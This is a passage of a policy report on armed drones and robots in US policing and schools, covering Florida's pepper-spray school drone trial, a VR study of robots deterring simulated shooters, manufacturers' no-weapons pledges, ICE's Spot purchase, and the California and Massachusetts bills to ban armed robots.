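Florida legislators budgeted $557,000 for a trial in 2025–26, and in November 2025 the state chose the Volusia, Broward and Leon school districts. The schools are Deltona High School, north of Orlando, Boyd H. Anderson High School, near Fort Lauderdale, and Godby High School in Tallahassee. Early in 2026 the company expected all three to be running by the end of March, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (2026). But Deltona, the first to install the system, did so only at the end of the school year. The school has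 about 1,700 students, and 39 drones were planned for the building. That summer, before the drones had responded to any real emergency, the state approved another $564,000.

Georgia's legislators approved roughly $500,000 for drones at five schools. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that at the end of July 2026 the state had still not chosen the schools, and that a mother near Atlanta had learned from the television news that her child's school was a candidate. Within a month, Marston listed five Georgia schools alongside the three Florida counties in an interview with Von Quednow for *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*. In Colorado, a new charter school, John Adams Academy, is paying for its own drones.

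Marston's accounts of the company's progress need some checking, because he has made premature claims before. In August 2025 he said installations were under way in four Texas school districts and a university. A few months later, The Texas Tribune found that the Boerne district, which was testing the drones, had signed no contract, and that Spring Branch, where parents were raising money, had made no commitment. In October 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described Deltona as the first school to try the system.

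In May 2026 the Appropriations Committee of the US House of Representatives urged the Justice Department to let schools spend some federal safety grants on American-made, non-lethal drones. The company charges about $8 per student a month, according to The Texas Tribune. At that rate, a school the size of Deltona would pay roughly $163,000 a year. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, and now runs the gun-control group March for Our Lives, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such spending takes money and attention from preventing shootings.

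### Fifteen seconds

Marston argues that drones could reach a school shooter sooner than police. He says that most of the killing happens in the first 120 seconds, while police take five to eight minutes to arrive. In Nashville in 2023, officers killed a school shooter within three minutes of arriving, but six people were already dead. A drone flying at 50 miles an hour could possibly cross a large school in 15 seconds, which no officer could reliably do.

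But the 15 seconds start when somebody presses the button, and the pilots must then find the gunman. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once, and the attacker has moved by the time anyone works out the location. The drones can't open doors. Schools lock their classrooms during a shooting, which protects the people inside but confines the drones mostly to the corridors. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the drones could not have got through locked doors like those at Uvalde, where the gunman was in a classroom. The drones can break ordinary windows, but not ones with ballistic film, which some schools fit to keep gunmen out.

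Once a drone arrives, the pilot has to pick the right person. Curtis Lavarello, who leads the School Safety Advocacy Council, a consultancy, worries that a pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman. Kenneth Trump, another consultant, warns on the website of National School Safety and Security Services that a pilot could mistake an armed school officer for the gunman, and that pepper spray spreads to bystanders, some of whom may have asthma or other breathing problems. EFF points out that if a gunman shoots at the drone, the bullets could hit people fleeing behind it. Marston has quoted Ukrainian soldiers as saying that they lost one drone to gunfire in 600 missions, but shots that miss a drone can still hit people in a crowded hallway.

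The company responds by pointing to the skill of its pilots, who train regularly in real and simulated buildings. In NewsNation's *Company looks to deploy drones to combat school shootings*, Marston says that the pilots can reduce the risk of collateral damage and that more than 95 percent of people who see a live demonstration are won over. A demonstration can show that a drone is fast and can knock over a dummy, but not how a pilot would do with 1,700 frightened teenagers running in all directions and a false report about where the gunman is.

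No one has used the drones in a real shooting, and Florida's trial is unlikely to settle whether they work. The state plans to count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. Shootings are so rare that three schools will probably see none. Most violent incidents in schools are fights, which the drones are not meant to stop. Marston says he wants a formal study in a peer-reviewed journal and has applied for grants to pay for one.

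### An experiment with simulated shooters

The closest thing to a controlled test is a Pennsylvania State University study that used ground robots rather than drones. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025) had 150 men, on average 23 years old, play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado, where two students carried out a massacre in 1999. Each man had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as he could. In the trials with robots, one on each floor tried to get in his way.

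Some robots raced to where the software predicted the man would be in five seconds, and others followed him at five metres. Some robots only moved, some also had a siren and flashing lights, and some released smoke as well. McClurg tested four of the six combinations on 30 men each and compared the results with those of 30 men who faced no robot.

| Robot | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
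| Aggressive, no distractions | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Aggressive, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |
| Following, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |

The best robot cut the number of victims by 46.6 percent, a result that remained significant after correction for the study's many comparisons (p = 0.001). Robots of all kinds together cut it by about a quarter, which was not quite significant after the correction (p = 0.057). Smoke made the clearest difference, because the shooters could not see their targets. Adding only the siren and lights to an aggressive robot made no significant difference.

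This offers limited support for the school drones. They carry sirens and strobe lights but apparently no smoke, so the nearest match is the third row of the table, where there were 17 percent fewer victims than with no robot. With 30 men in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Pepper in the eyes or ramming might work as well as smoke or better, but McClurg tested neither.

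The simulation also left out the hardest parts of the problem. It assumed that cameras always told the robots where the shooter was, so they could never chase the wrong person, and that their sensors and motors worked perfectly. It left shooters who learn to ignore or destroy the robot for later work. Smoke could also slow people trying to escape, which McClurg wants to study. The players were volunteers with nothing at stake, although earlier work by the same laboratory found that such players resembled real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims.

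The simulated robots were autonomous. McClurg envisages using machines that already work in the school, such as cleaning robots. An alarm or emergency staff would activate them, and they would then find, approach and distract the gunman by themselves. Most people would not call a robot that blinds someone with smoke a weapon, but one armed with pepper spray would fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The school drones rely on a pilot for every move, and the experiment did not test how well pilots would do.

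### When a private pilot uses force

Police officers who misuse force answer to a chain of command and, in many states, to a licensing body that can end their careers. A pilot in Austin is outside that system. The robot rules of Oakland and San Francisco would not cover the pilot either, because they bind police departments, not a firm that a school hires. Trump's questions for school boards include who is legally responsible if a drone injures an innocent person and whether the district's insurer has accepted the risk.

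No court has had to decide who is legally responsible when a school drone hurts someone, but general American law gives some idea. A state can usually prosecute someone who acts elsewhere and causes harm inside its borders, so Florida could charge a pilot in Texas. The pilot would rely on the ordinary right to defend other people, which civilians also have but which requires a reasonable belief that the target was dangerous. An injured student could also sue the company for negligence. The company's contract with the school might shift the cost to the district, and many states cap what a public body has to pay.

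A constitutional claim is less certain. Section 1983, the statute behind most suits over police force, covers private companies only when they act on the state's behalf. A firm paid by the state to use force in a public school may well qualify, but courts decide this case by case. If the statute applied, the pilots might have less protection than police officers, because the Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to guards at a privately run prison in 1997. A student whom a pilot rammed by mistake could then have an easier case against the company than against a police department. A bystander who only breathed the pepper would have a harder case, because the Fourth Amendment mainly covers force used on someone intentionally.

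It may be harder to work out who was responsible for a mistake. In Dallas, the police chief gave the order and everyone involved worked for him. In a school, a teacher might press the button by mistake, a police officer might give the wrong description, a company commander might decide to engage and a pilot might then hit the wrong student. These people work for three different organisations, which could blame one another. Two of Smith's laws would have dealt with part of this problem. The first required one identified operator to accept responsibility beforehand, and the third required every recording to go to an oversight committee. A state could write both conditions into its contract with the company. Florida's plans for judging its trial, as The Philadelphia Inquirer describes them, include no review of individual uses of force.

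## Manufacturers' pledges and federal purchases

Axon set its own conditions for the Taser drone and voluntarily paused the project. Other manufacturers have promised not to arm their machines, and in much of the United States these promises are the most specific limit on arming police robots. In 2026 the head of the largest American drone maker abandoned part of his company's promise, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, bought robot dogs whose manufacturer forbids customers to arm them.

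### A rifle on a robot dog

In October 2021, at an Army trade show in Washington, Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia exhibited a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back. SWORD International, a gunmaker, had built the weapon and gave its effective range as 1,200 metres. A person aimed and fired it remotely. Ghost's chief executive, Jiren Parikh, said the company would not tell government customers how to use its robots, though it sold only to the United States and its allies.

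The armed robot was a military product, but Ghost also had customers in law enforcement. Within four months the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and the Border Patrol, was publicising its tests of unarmed Ghost robots for patrolling the Mexican border. No federal statute specifically prohibited the department from buying the version with the rifle.

Amateurs were also arming robots. In February 2021 an art collective called MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, the robot dog made by Boston Dynamics, and let people fire it over the internet, despite the company's objections. Contreras (2022) reports in *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* that more videos of armed robots followed, some showing modified Spots.

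### The open letter of October 2022

Boston Dynamics responded by organising an open letter, which five other firms signed: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Ghost Robotics did not sign. In the letter, reproduced in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the signatories pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support others who do. They also pledged to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that might reduce the risk. They asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse, and Boston Dynamics later sponsored state bills to do so.

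The pledge did not cover most of the machines that police had used for force. It applied only to the signatories' own products, and Remotec, which made the Dallas robot, had not signed. The companies also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They blamed "a small number of people" for "makeshift efforts" to arm commercial robots, a description that fits MSCHF much better than Ghost, whose armed robot was a professional product.

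The letter also did not define a weapon. When a reporter asked whether a robot stomping someone to death would break Boston Dynamics' principles, a spokesperson answered that the terms of sale prohibit harming people, according to Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a RoboCop*. The company did not say whether any particular police uses would violate its commitment.

### Terms of sale, resale and modification

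A pledge binds only the company that makes it, so Boston Dynamics uses contracts to bind its customers. When it first sold Spot online, for just under $75,000, buyers had to agree not to arm it, as CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale* reported. The company's *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* says the terms ban using its products as weapons, "to enable weapons", or "to harm or intimidate any person or animal". Police must also tell the company how they will use Spot before it ships one, Kelly reports, and American police must adopt and publish a policy on its use, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*.

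Read strictly, these terms would rule out some police work that the company supports. In the Hyannis standoff, an operator used Spot to corner an armed man before officers used tear gas, and one could fairly say that the operator was intimidating him or enabling a weapon. Boston Dynamics evidently reads its terms more loosely, and because they are part of its own contract, a court will probably never be asked to interpret them.

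The remedies are also uncertain. Buyers accept the company's ethical principles, which say it will take "appropriate measures" if someone uses its products for harm, but the company did not answer NHPR's questions about what happens after a violation. Under ordinary contract law it could refuse repairs, updates and further sales, or sue. Damages would be small, because a manufacturer loses little money when a customer misuses its robot. Someone injured by the robot usually could not sue under the contract. The company is in a stronger legal position with a leased Spot, because it still owns the machine.

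Resale weakens the ban further, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. A department that sells its old Spot at auction may be in breach, but the new owner may have promised nothing. The manufacturer can't use patent law to restrict the new owner either, because the Supreme Court held in a 2017 case about printer cartridges that a company's patent rights in an item end when it sells it. Manufacturers have more control over software, since they usually license it instead of selling it and can refuse a licence to the next owner.

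Spot is easy to modify because it is designed to carry equipment, some of which Boston Dynamics sells. The company's software would have trouble distinguishing a gas sensor from a gas canister bolted on in its place. The company may never find out about the change unless the owner posts a video.

### Skydio's case against red lines

Skydio, the largest American drone manufacturer, made a similar promise in 2020. Its published principles say "We will not put weapons on our drones" and commit the company to opposing fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 15 June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said that the company had "gotten some things wrong" by leading people to think it would stop the military from arming its drones. He explained his position in an interview with The Verge, *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*.

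Bry thinks people who answer to voters should make decisions about weapons. Soldiers risk their lives under elected leaders, and he called it "dangerously misguided" for engineers in a Silicon Valley office to overrule them. He argued that the police also answer to the public, because voters elect sheriffs, mayors usually appoint police chiefs, and city councils approve Skydio's police contracts at meetings where residents can object.

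The police cases strengthen Bry's argument. Oakland's police and its civilian commission spent weeks negotiating a rule that lets a robot deliver pepper spray. If the city's robot were a Spot, Boston Dynamics, which Oakland's voters did not elect, could override that decision with its ban on weapons. A company can also drop its promise without asking anyone, as Skydio did. People who want robots to stay unarmed therefore have reason to agree with Bry that the rule should come from somewhere other than the manufacturers.

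Bry also argues that bans restrain the wrong customers, because the American military would probably obey a supplier's terms or buy nothing, while terrorists would ignore them. That is a good reason to doubt that terms of sale can stop terrorists. But police departments have lawyers and depend on their suppliers for support, so they are the sort of customer a ban would restrain.

The remaining argument, the appeal to elected government, depends on elected officials deciding how police may use the drones. California's AB 481 requires councils to approve the uses of police equipment, but in most places a council that approves a drone contract is voting only on a purchase. Skydio also offers a public dashboard of police flights. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) objects that such a record did not stop New York police from keeping the company's drones above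 "No Kings" protesters, which the site's editor saw them do.

DroneXL calls Bry's position coherent but self-serving, since Skydio sells to the military and the argument removes every limit on what it may build. The site also says the Army's tests in Germany, in which soldiers dropped live grenades from a Skydio drone, are exactly what the 2020 principle ruled out. That goes a little too far, because the soldiers used a 3D-printed device to drop the grenades and Skydio had promised only that it would not put weapons on drones itself. The signatories of the 2022 letter also promised not to support others in doing so.

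Bry was talking about the military when he rejected red lines, but EFF, the digital-rights group, concluded that Skydio would not restrict any of its customers. Bry did not say that, though it is hard to see on what grounds he would refuse a police department whose council had approved a weapon. EFF also argued that companies' ethics now matter more than the law in determining whether American police arm drones, and it urged legislators to ban all use of force by drones and robots, including less-lethal force. EFF and Bry agree that elected officials should decide, but they disagree about whether suppliers should hold back in the meantime.

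Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. The law does not cover ground robots.

### ICE buys Spot

On 27 August 2026 ICE published a forecast that it would spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robots. It wanted them for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" and did not mention weapons, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). Berkemeyer's *ICE To Spend $2 Million On Strange New Kind Of K-9 Unit* cites an NBC News report that a senior official said the robots would not make arrests.

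The purchase followed on 25 September. *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company* (Wriston and Chapin, 2026) reports that ICE placed a $1,304,296 order with the distributor RADeCO without competing bids. RADeCO sells a customised Spot named Cerberus for bomb disposal and for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that ICE will use the robots to search dangerous places such as tunnels at the Mexican border.

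The equipment fits those purposes, and nothing in the public record suggests that ICE plans to arm the robots. But ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs made the purchase, and Wriston and Chapin could not establish why a tactical office needed the full detection package.

It is also unclear whether the manufacturer's terms apply to the order, because ICE bought a modified robot from a reseller, RADeCO. Boston Dynamics told reporters that "any attempted weaponization" of its robots is "strictly prohibited". Whether that prohibition binds ICE depends on the terms of RADeCO's sale. If the manufacturer's terms did carry over, ICE would have to publish a policy on Spot before using it, so publishing one would suggest that they did.

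Even then, Boston Dynamics could do little to enforce them. Contractors with a claim against the federal government generally have to seek money in a specialised court or before an appeals board, and judges will not ordinarily order an agency to honour a contract. The company could cut off support and refuse to sell ICE more robots, but ICE could then buy from Ghost Robotics or use the Canadian smoke-bomb robot it already has.

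### What would stop ICE from arming one

State and local rules would not bind federal officers. AB 481 applies to California's own agencies, and under the Constitution a state generally cannot regulate how federal officers do their jobs.

The Fourth Amendment limits the force that ICE officers may use, whatever the weapon, and a federal regulation allows immigration officers to use deadly force only when they reasonably believe it is necessary to protect themselves or others from imminent danger of death or serious injury. An officer who used an armed Spot to kill someone merely for fleeing would break that rule, just as he would with a pistol. Neither the amendment nor the regulation stops ICE from arming the robot. Homeland Security's internal policies could prohibit it, but the department can rewrite them itself.

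Victims would also find it harder to sue than they would after a shooting by city police. Section 1983, the usual basis for suits against city police, covers people acting under state law. The Supreme Court has allowed similar suits against federal officers only in narrow circumstances, and in 2022 it rejected one against a Border Patrol agent accused of excessive force. A victim could still seek damages from the federal government under a separate statute.

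Political pressure has had little effect on ICE's equipment so far. In the week of the Spot forecast, 16 senators asked the agency to drop a $16.7 million purchase of gloves that deliver electric shocks, and The Next Web reports that ICE announced the award hours later. Bry's argument depends on elected officials having control over such decisions. Congress has that control when it writes a limit into law, as it did for one kind of armed drone in 2026.

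### The spending clause on long-range drones

The Coast Guard, which is part of Homeland Security, is buying MQ-9 drones to patrol the sea. The military flies armed versions of the same aircraft, and since September 2025 it has attacked boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. The Coast Guard had announced no plan to arm its own drones. Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones* (2026) reports that negotiators from both parties still added a ban to the department's spending bill. One aide explained the ban as "a desire to keep the status quo". The first draft covered money from "this Act or any other act", which would also have stopped the Pentagon from buying armed drones. The House corrected the wording by unanimous consent.

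The bill stalled after Homeland Security personnel killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis on 24 January. Democrats refused to fund ICE and the Border Patrol without new limits on immigration enforcement, and the department partly shut down for 76 days. The president signed the final act on 30 April 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Spending Laws Finally Complete* (2026). The act kept the ban as Section 219, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026).

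A section of the U.S. Senate's *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) prohibits the Department of Homeland Security from using money from "this or any prior Act" to buy "long-range unmanned aircraft with kinetic capabilities" or to equip long-range drones with them. The section defines neither "long-range" nor "kinetic". It plainly covers a missile on an MQ-9. It almost certainly doesn't cover a small drone that a local field office flies around a building, and it doesn't cover Spot, which is not an aircraft. The department could also ask the military to fly its own armed drones, since the section restricts only what the department buys and equips.

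The ban covers only money from "this or any prior Act", a limit that matters most for ICE. The April act gave the agency nothing, but in the summer of 2026 Congress gave it more than three times its annual funding, NHPR reports. Unless Congress repeated the ban in that later act, the clause does not stop ICE from spending the new money on an armed long-range drone.

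## California and Massachusetts: statewide bans and the police exception

Unlike a manufacturer's promise, which binds at most its own customers, a state law binds everyone in the state. Boston Dynamics had asked for such laws in the 2022 open letter, and it backed bills in California and Massachusetts that would make it illegal to arm a robot. Both bills also covered the police, except for bomb disposal and a few other tasks. California's governor vetoed the California bill in 2024 because he thought it would stop police from using robots in helpful ways. The Massachusetts House passed a much harsher bill in May 2026.

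### California's AB 2681

Akilah Weber, a Democratic Assembly member, wrote AB 2681. Her mother, Shirley Weber, had led the campaign for California's "necessary" test for deadly force. Akilah Weber had introduced a similar bill in 2023, but every hearing on it was cancelled.

Boston Dynamics sponsored the new bill, which in California means it proposed the idea and lobbied for it. The other supporters in June 2024 were two robotics industry groups, a drone software company and Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, according to the Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis, *AB 2681* (2024). The committee knew of no opponents.

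Weber's argument was mostly about private citizens. She pointed to viral videos of robots firing guns at targets and drones dropping training grenades on volunteers, and worried that viewers would think it was fine to copy them. She also thought armed robots on the street would damage the companies that make robots to help people.

The bill defined a robotic device as a machine that can move and that "operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor", whether it follows commands, reacts to its sensors or does both. The definition covered drones and ground robots, whether remotely operated or autonomous. In the last of the versions reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024), a weapon was a device "specifically designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation, or great bodily injury", and the examples included stun guns and chemical irritants as well as firearms and explosives.

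The committee's staff warned that the bill would also penalize people it wasn't aimed at, such as BattleBots contestants, whose remote-controlled robots fight each other with flamethrowers and blades. Later versions exempted supervised robot competitions, academic research, film props that fire blanks, and companies seeking their first contract with the Defense Department. They also cut the fine from $5,000–$25,000 to $100–$2,000. California surcharges roughly quadruple such fines, so the maximum total would have been about $8,200.

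The police exception let government officials use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, to train for that work, and to destroy property when there was "an imminent, deadly threat to human life". The committee's staff concluded that police could not use an armed robot in any other situation, and cited the 2016 killing in Dallas as an example of what the bill would prohibit.

Between June and the end of August, an amendment replaced the exemption for the Defense Department with one for any "governmental entity", which would have freed every police department in the state from the ban. A later amendment restored the narrower wording, so the final bill's coverage of the police was not an oversight.

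### Newsom's veto

The Assembly first passed the bill 71 to 0, and nobody in either chamber voted against it, according to ACLU California Action (2024), the ACLU's state lobbying arm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) supported Weber's aim but objected that the bill would prohibit "beneficial law enforcement use". For example, he wrote, when armed suspects barricade themselves, police sometimes use remotely operated robots "to deploy less-lethal force to drive these suspects ...", but he did not defend using robots to kill.

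Newsom was right about what the bill would do. A robot that releases tear gas carries a chemical irritant, and filling a room with gas does not destroy property. In January 2023, Dallas police ended a six-hour standoff at a drainage culvert by using a robot to release tear gas. Under the bill, a California department that did the same would have broken the law.

Supporters of the bill could have replied that officers can fire the gas themselves and use an unarmed robot to find the suspect, but that works when there is a window and somewhere safe to stand. At the culvert, the suspect's bullets had hit an officer's shield, and the robot with the gas meant that other officers did not have to approach him.

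An exception for less-lethal force against armed, barricaded suspects would have met Newsom's objection and left the ban on guns and bombs in place. But a California governor cannot rewrite a bill, and the legislature had finished its work for the year three weeks earlier, so anyone who wanted the exception needed to ask for it over the summer.

The ACLU's reply was about a different kind of robot. George Parampathu, one of its legislative attorneys, said that members of both parties agreed that "deploying killer police robots on domestic soil is a step too far". He accused Newsom of putting "the whims of the police lobby" and the profits of weapons manufacturers first. The charge about the police lobby is plausible, but the committee had no police opposition on record in June, so any lobbying by the police must have come late. The charge about manufacturers is odd, since a robot manufacturer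 had sponsored the bill. The ACLU was not on the list of supporters in June.

The veto left California with no specific ban on arming a robot, a wider effect than Newsom's reason for it. State laws against private machine guns and bombs still apply, whatever carries the weapon. Police remain subject to AB 481, which lets each city or county decide how its officers may use military equipment. A two-thirds vote in each chamber could have overridden the veto, but California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. When the law firm Mintz reviewed state legislation in July 2026, AB 2681 was still the only California bill it cited.

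### Massachusetts moves from fines to prison

Boston Dynamics is based in Massachusetts, where state senator Michael Moore and state representative Lindsay Sabadosa first filed a ban in 2023. Their bill, like the first version of AB 2681, would have fined violators between $5,000 and $25,000. The police clause in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.2483*, from 2023, is almost identical to California's, including the phrase "government officials acting in the public performance of their duties". The two states evidently worked from a common draft.

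The ACLU of Massachusetts supported the bill. In July 2024 the state Senate attached Senator Mike Moore's ban to a $2.86 billion economic development bill, according to his *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I*. The ban did not become law, and Moore and Sabadosa filed it again for the 2025–26 session.

Boston Dynamics, the non-profit MassRobotics and the drone industry's trade association testified for the Senate version in July 2025. In October the legislature's Judiciary Committee combined Sabadosa's bill with another member's proposal on the unauthorised use of drones (Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, 2025). The House budget committee then produced a new version, H.5444, which replaces fines with prison terms for offences involving armed robots.

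The House passed H.5444 by 155 to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to the Speaker's press release, *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (Mariano, 2026). Michael Day, who presented the bill, cited two recent plots. A Tennessee man had prepared to attack an energy substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager had planned to set off an explosive on a drone at a Pride parade in Phoenix (Athol Daily News, 2026). Those cases show that the danger is real, but the authorities caught both men without such a law. The bill would matter more where nobody has planned an attack, as with the people Mintz mentions who sell robots with flamethrowers and mount machine guns on robot dogs.

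### What H.5444 would prohibit

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* starts with nearly the same definition of a robot as California's, and it names drones as an example. Its definition of a weapon is broader, covering anything designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or physically injure a person, so a weapon need not be capable of great harm. Its examples include firearms, explosives, chemical irritants and projectiles such as rubber bullets.

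The main offence is knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a robot with a weapon on it. A first offender would spend at least 18 months and at most five years in custody, and a judge could not suspend the sentence or grant probation. A second offence carries five to seven years, a third seven to ten, and later ones ten to fifteen.

The penalties are severe and the offence is broad. Somebody who attached a can of pepper spray to a hobby drone and never flew it would face the same minimum penalty as somebody who attached a rifle. The attorney general could grant waivers for entertainment and education, so an art collective that wanted to repeat the 2021 stunt with a paintball gun on a robot dog could apply for one first.

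The bill would also bar the school drones now being tested in Florida, because pepper spray is a chemical irritant and the company that flies them is not a police agency. A waiver for "educational" purposes would probably not cover spraying a gunman just because he is in a school.

Another clause prohibits using any robot, armed or not, to threaten to commit a crime, to criminally harass someone, or to "physically restrain or to attempt to physically restrain" a person. It applies to police and other officials "acting under color of law", and the police exception does not cover it. The penalty for a first offence is up to two and a half years in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

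The restraint clause could cover a tactic that Massachusetts police have already used. In the Hyannis standoff of 2024, a state police operator used an unarmed Spot robot to corner an armed man. A prosecutor could call that an attempt to restrain him, though a defence lawyer would answer that the robot only stood in his way. The clause would more clearly cover what police did that year in Lubbock, Texas, where the operator drove a bomb robot on top of a wounded suspect.

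### The police exception

H.5444 lets police possess or operate an armed robot to destroy or defuse explosives, including suspected ones. They may also use one "for the destruction of property" while somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The last clause, (iii), allows testing and training, but it mistakenly refers to the uses in clauses "(ii) and (iii)", which includes itself. The drafters presumably meant (i) and (ii). Read literally, the clause would not let a bomb squad practise bomb disposal with its robot.

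Summaries of the bill have made the exception sound much broader than it is. Winchester News (2026) reported that police could use weaponised robots "to respond to imminent threats". Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) gave "emergency situations involving imminent threats" as an example of permitted use. Neither mentioned that the weapon must be for destroying property.

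The omission matters in a case like Dallas, where officers knowingly operated a robot carrying a pound of explosive, which is a weapon under the bill. They would have needed an exception. Under the version reported in the press, they could have claimed one because they believed that Micah Johnson was about to shoot more of them. Under the actual text, an imminent threat is not enough. The officers set off the charge to kill Johnson, not to destroy property, so they would have committed a crime with a mandatory prison sentence.

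The officers' best defence would have been necessity, a general defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. Their lawyers might also have cited the explosives clause, since Johnson said he had planted bombs and police thought he might have one with him. But the police chief had told his officers to find a way to neutralise Johnson, and nobody described the operation as bomb disposal.

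The 2018 bombing of Michael Grendell's house in Dixmont, Maine, is a harder case, because state police said they meant to drive him out. If they had been in Massachusetts with H.5444 in force, they could have argued that they were destroying property during an imminent threat. That fits the wording of the exception, which does not require the building to be empty. The general law on force would still apply to the danger to Grendell, but the bill's ban on armed robots might not.

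AB 2681 had the same weakness because its property clause was nearly identical. An amendment could fix this by allowing police to destroy property only if they do not expect the blast to injure anyone.

| Case | California's AB 2681 | Massachusetts's H.5444 |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2016: explosive set off beside a gunman | Illegal | Illegal |
| Dixmont, Maine, 2018: explosive set off in a house to drive a gunman out | Arguably legal, as destruction of property | Arguably legal, as destruction of property |
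| Lubbock, Texas, 2024: robot fills a hotel room with tear gas | Illegal | Illegal |
| Lubbock, 2024: robot driven on top of the suspect | No rule on using the robot's weight | Probably illegal, as physical restraint |
| Sacramento County, 2026: drone with a magnet takes away a knife | Legal | Probably legal |
| School drones with pepper spray | Illegal | Illegal |

The two bills treat tear gas the same way, so Newsom's objection applies equally to the Massachusetts bill. The House vote there suggests that few members were concerned about it.

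### Warrants, reports and lawsuits

H.5444 requires police to get a warrant before they send an armed robot onto private property or use it for surveillance, if an officer would need a warrant to do the same. The rule applies only to machines with a weapon or a bomb disruptor, although Winchester News reported that it covers "any drones or other robotic devices". The first bill, as the ACLU of Massachusetts described it, required a warrant whenever a robot entered private property, except in an emergency.

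The narrower rule will rarely make a difference. Police could use an armed robot only on a suspected bomb or to destroy property when a life is in danger, and in both situations officers can usually enter without a warrant. Police far more often fly an unarmed drone into a house to look around, and the bill would add no protection there beyond ordinary constitutional law.

Each police agency would have to send the state's public safety office quarterly reports on every use of an armed robot. The reports would list when it happened, the target and purpose, whether the robot carried a weapon, which exception applied, and whether there was a warrant. The office would publish the information once a year. The bill would not require agencies to report who approved the use, who operated the robot, or whether anybody was hurt.

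The right to sue may be the strongest part of the bill. Anyone harmed by a violation could seek damages or a court order, and a winning plaintiff would recover legal fees. San Francisco's ordinance rules out damages, and a federal suit has to get past qualified immunity. Under H.5444, a family in Johnson's position could argue that the robot carried a bomb and no exception applied, without having to prove that the threat had passed. It is less clear whom they could sue, because the bill does not mention the state's legal immunity, and courts usually want clear wording before they set it aside.

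### The last weeks of the session

After the House vote, H.5444 went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, which already had Moore's version. H.5444 was still there on 16 July 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*. Formal sessions were due to end on 31 July.

Mintz saw two ways for the bill to pass in time. The Senate could vote on it separately, or legislators could add it to the year's economic development bill, as the Senate had tried to do in 2024. The Senate amended its version of the economic bill on 16 July. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Text of the Senate amendment to the House Bill* (2026) records that Moore offered amendments on subjects including data centres and emergency ambulance bills, but it is unclear whether the robot ban was among them.

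It is also unclear whether the Senate acted on H.5444, either before the deadline or afterwards, but it probably did not. Four months later, Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, wrote for EFF that Americans had no laws protecting them from armed police drones and robots. This is an overstatement, because North Dakota limits lethal weapons on both and several other states ban armed police drones. But a specialist probably would not have written it if Massachusetts had just passed the broadest ban in the country. Massachusetts legislators can still pass bills in informal sessions until the new legislature takes over in January 2027, though a single member can block a bill in those sessions.

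### Should a ban include less-lethal force?

Proposals in other states also differ on whether to include the police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York bill aimed at civilians and a Montana proposal that would cover everyone, including local police.

EFF wants laws that cover the police with as few gaps as possible. In June 2026 it argued that following San Francisco would not be enough, because that city's ban applies only to deadly force by robots. EFF says a good law would cover drones as well as robots and prevent them from inflicting any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers or "kinetic strikes", in which the machine itself hits someone. It also says cities and states should not buy armed machines.

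H.5444 comes close to the rule EFF wants. It covers drones and ground robots, includes less-lethal weapons and makes it a crime for police to possess an armed robot except for the permitted uses. The main difference is that the bill regulates equipment, while EFF also wants to regulate harm. For example, EFF's rule would prohibit police from flying an unarmed drone into a suspect at 50 miles an hour, which would not violate the bill's ban on weapons.

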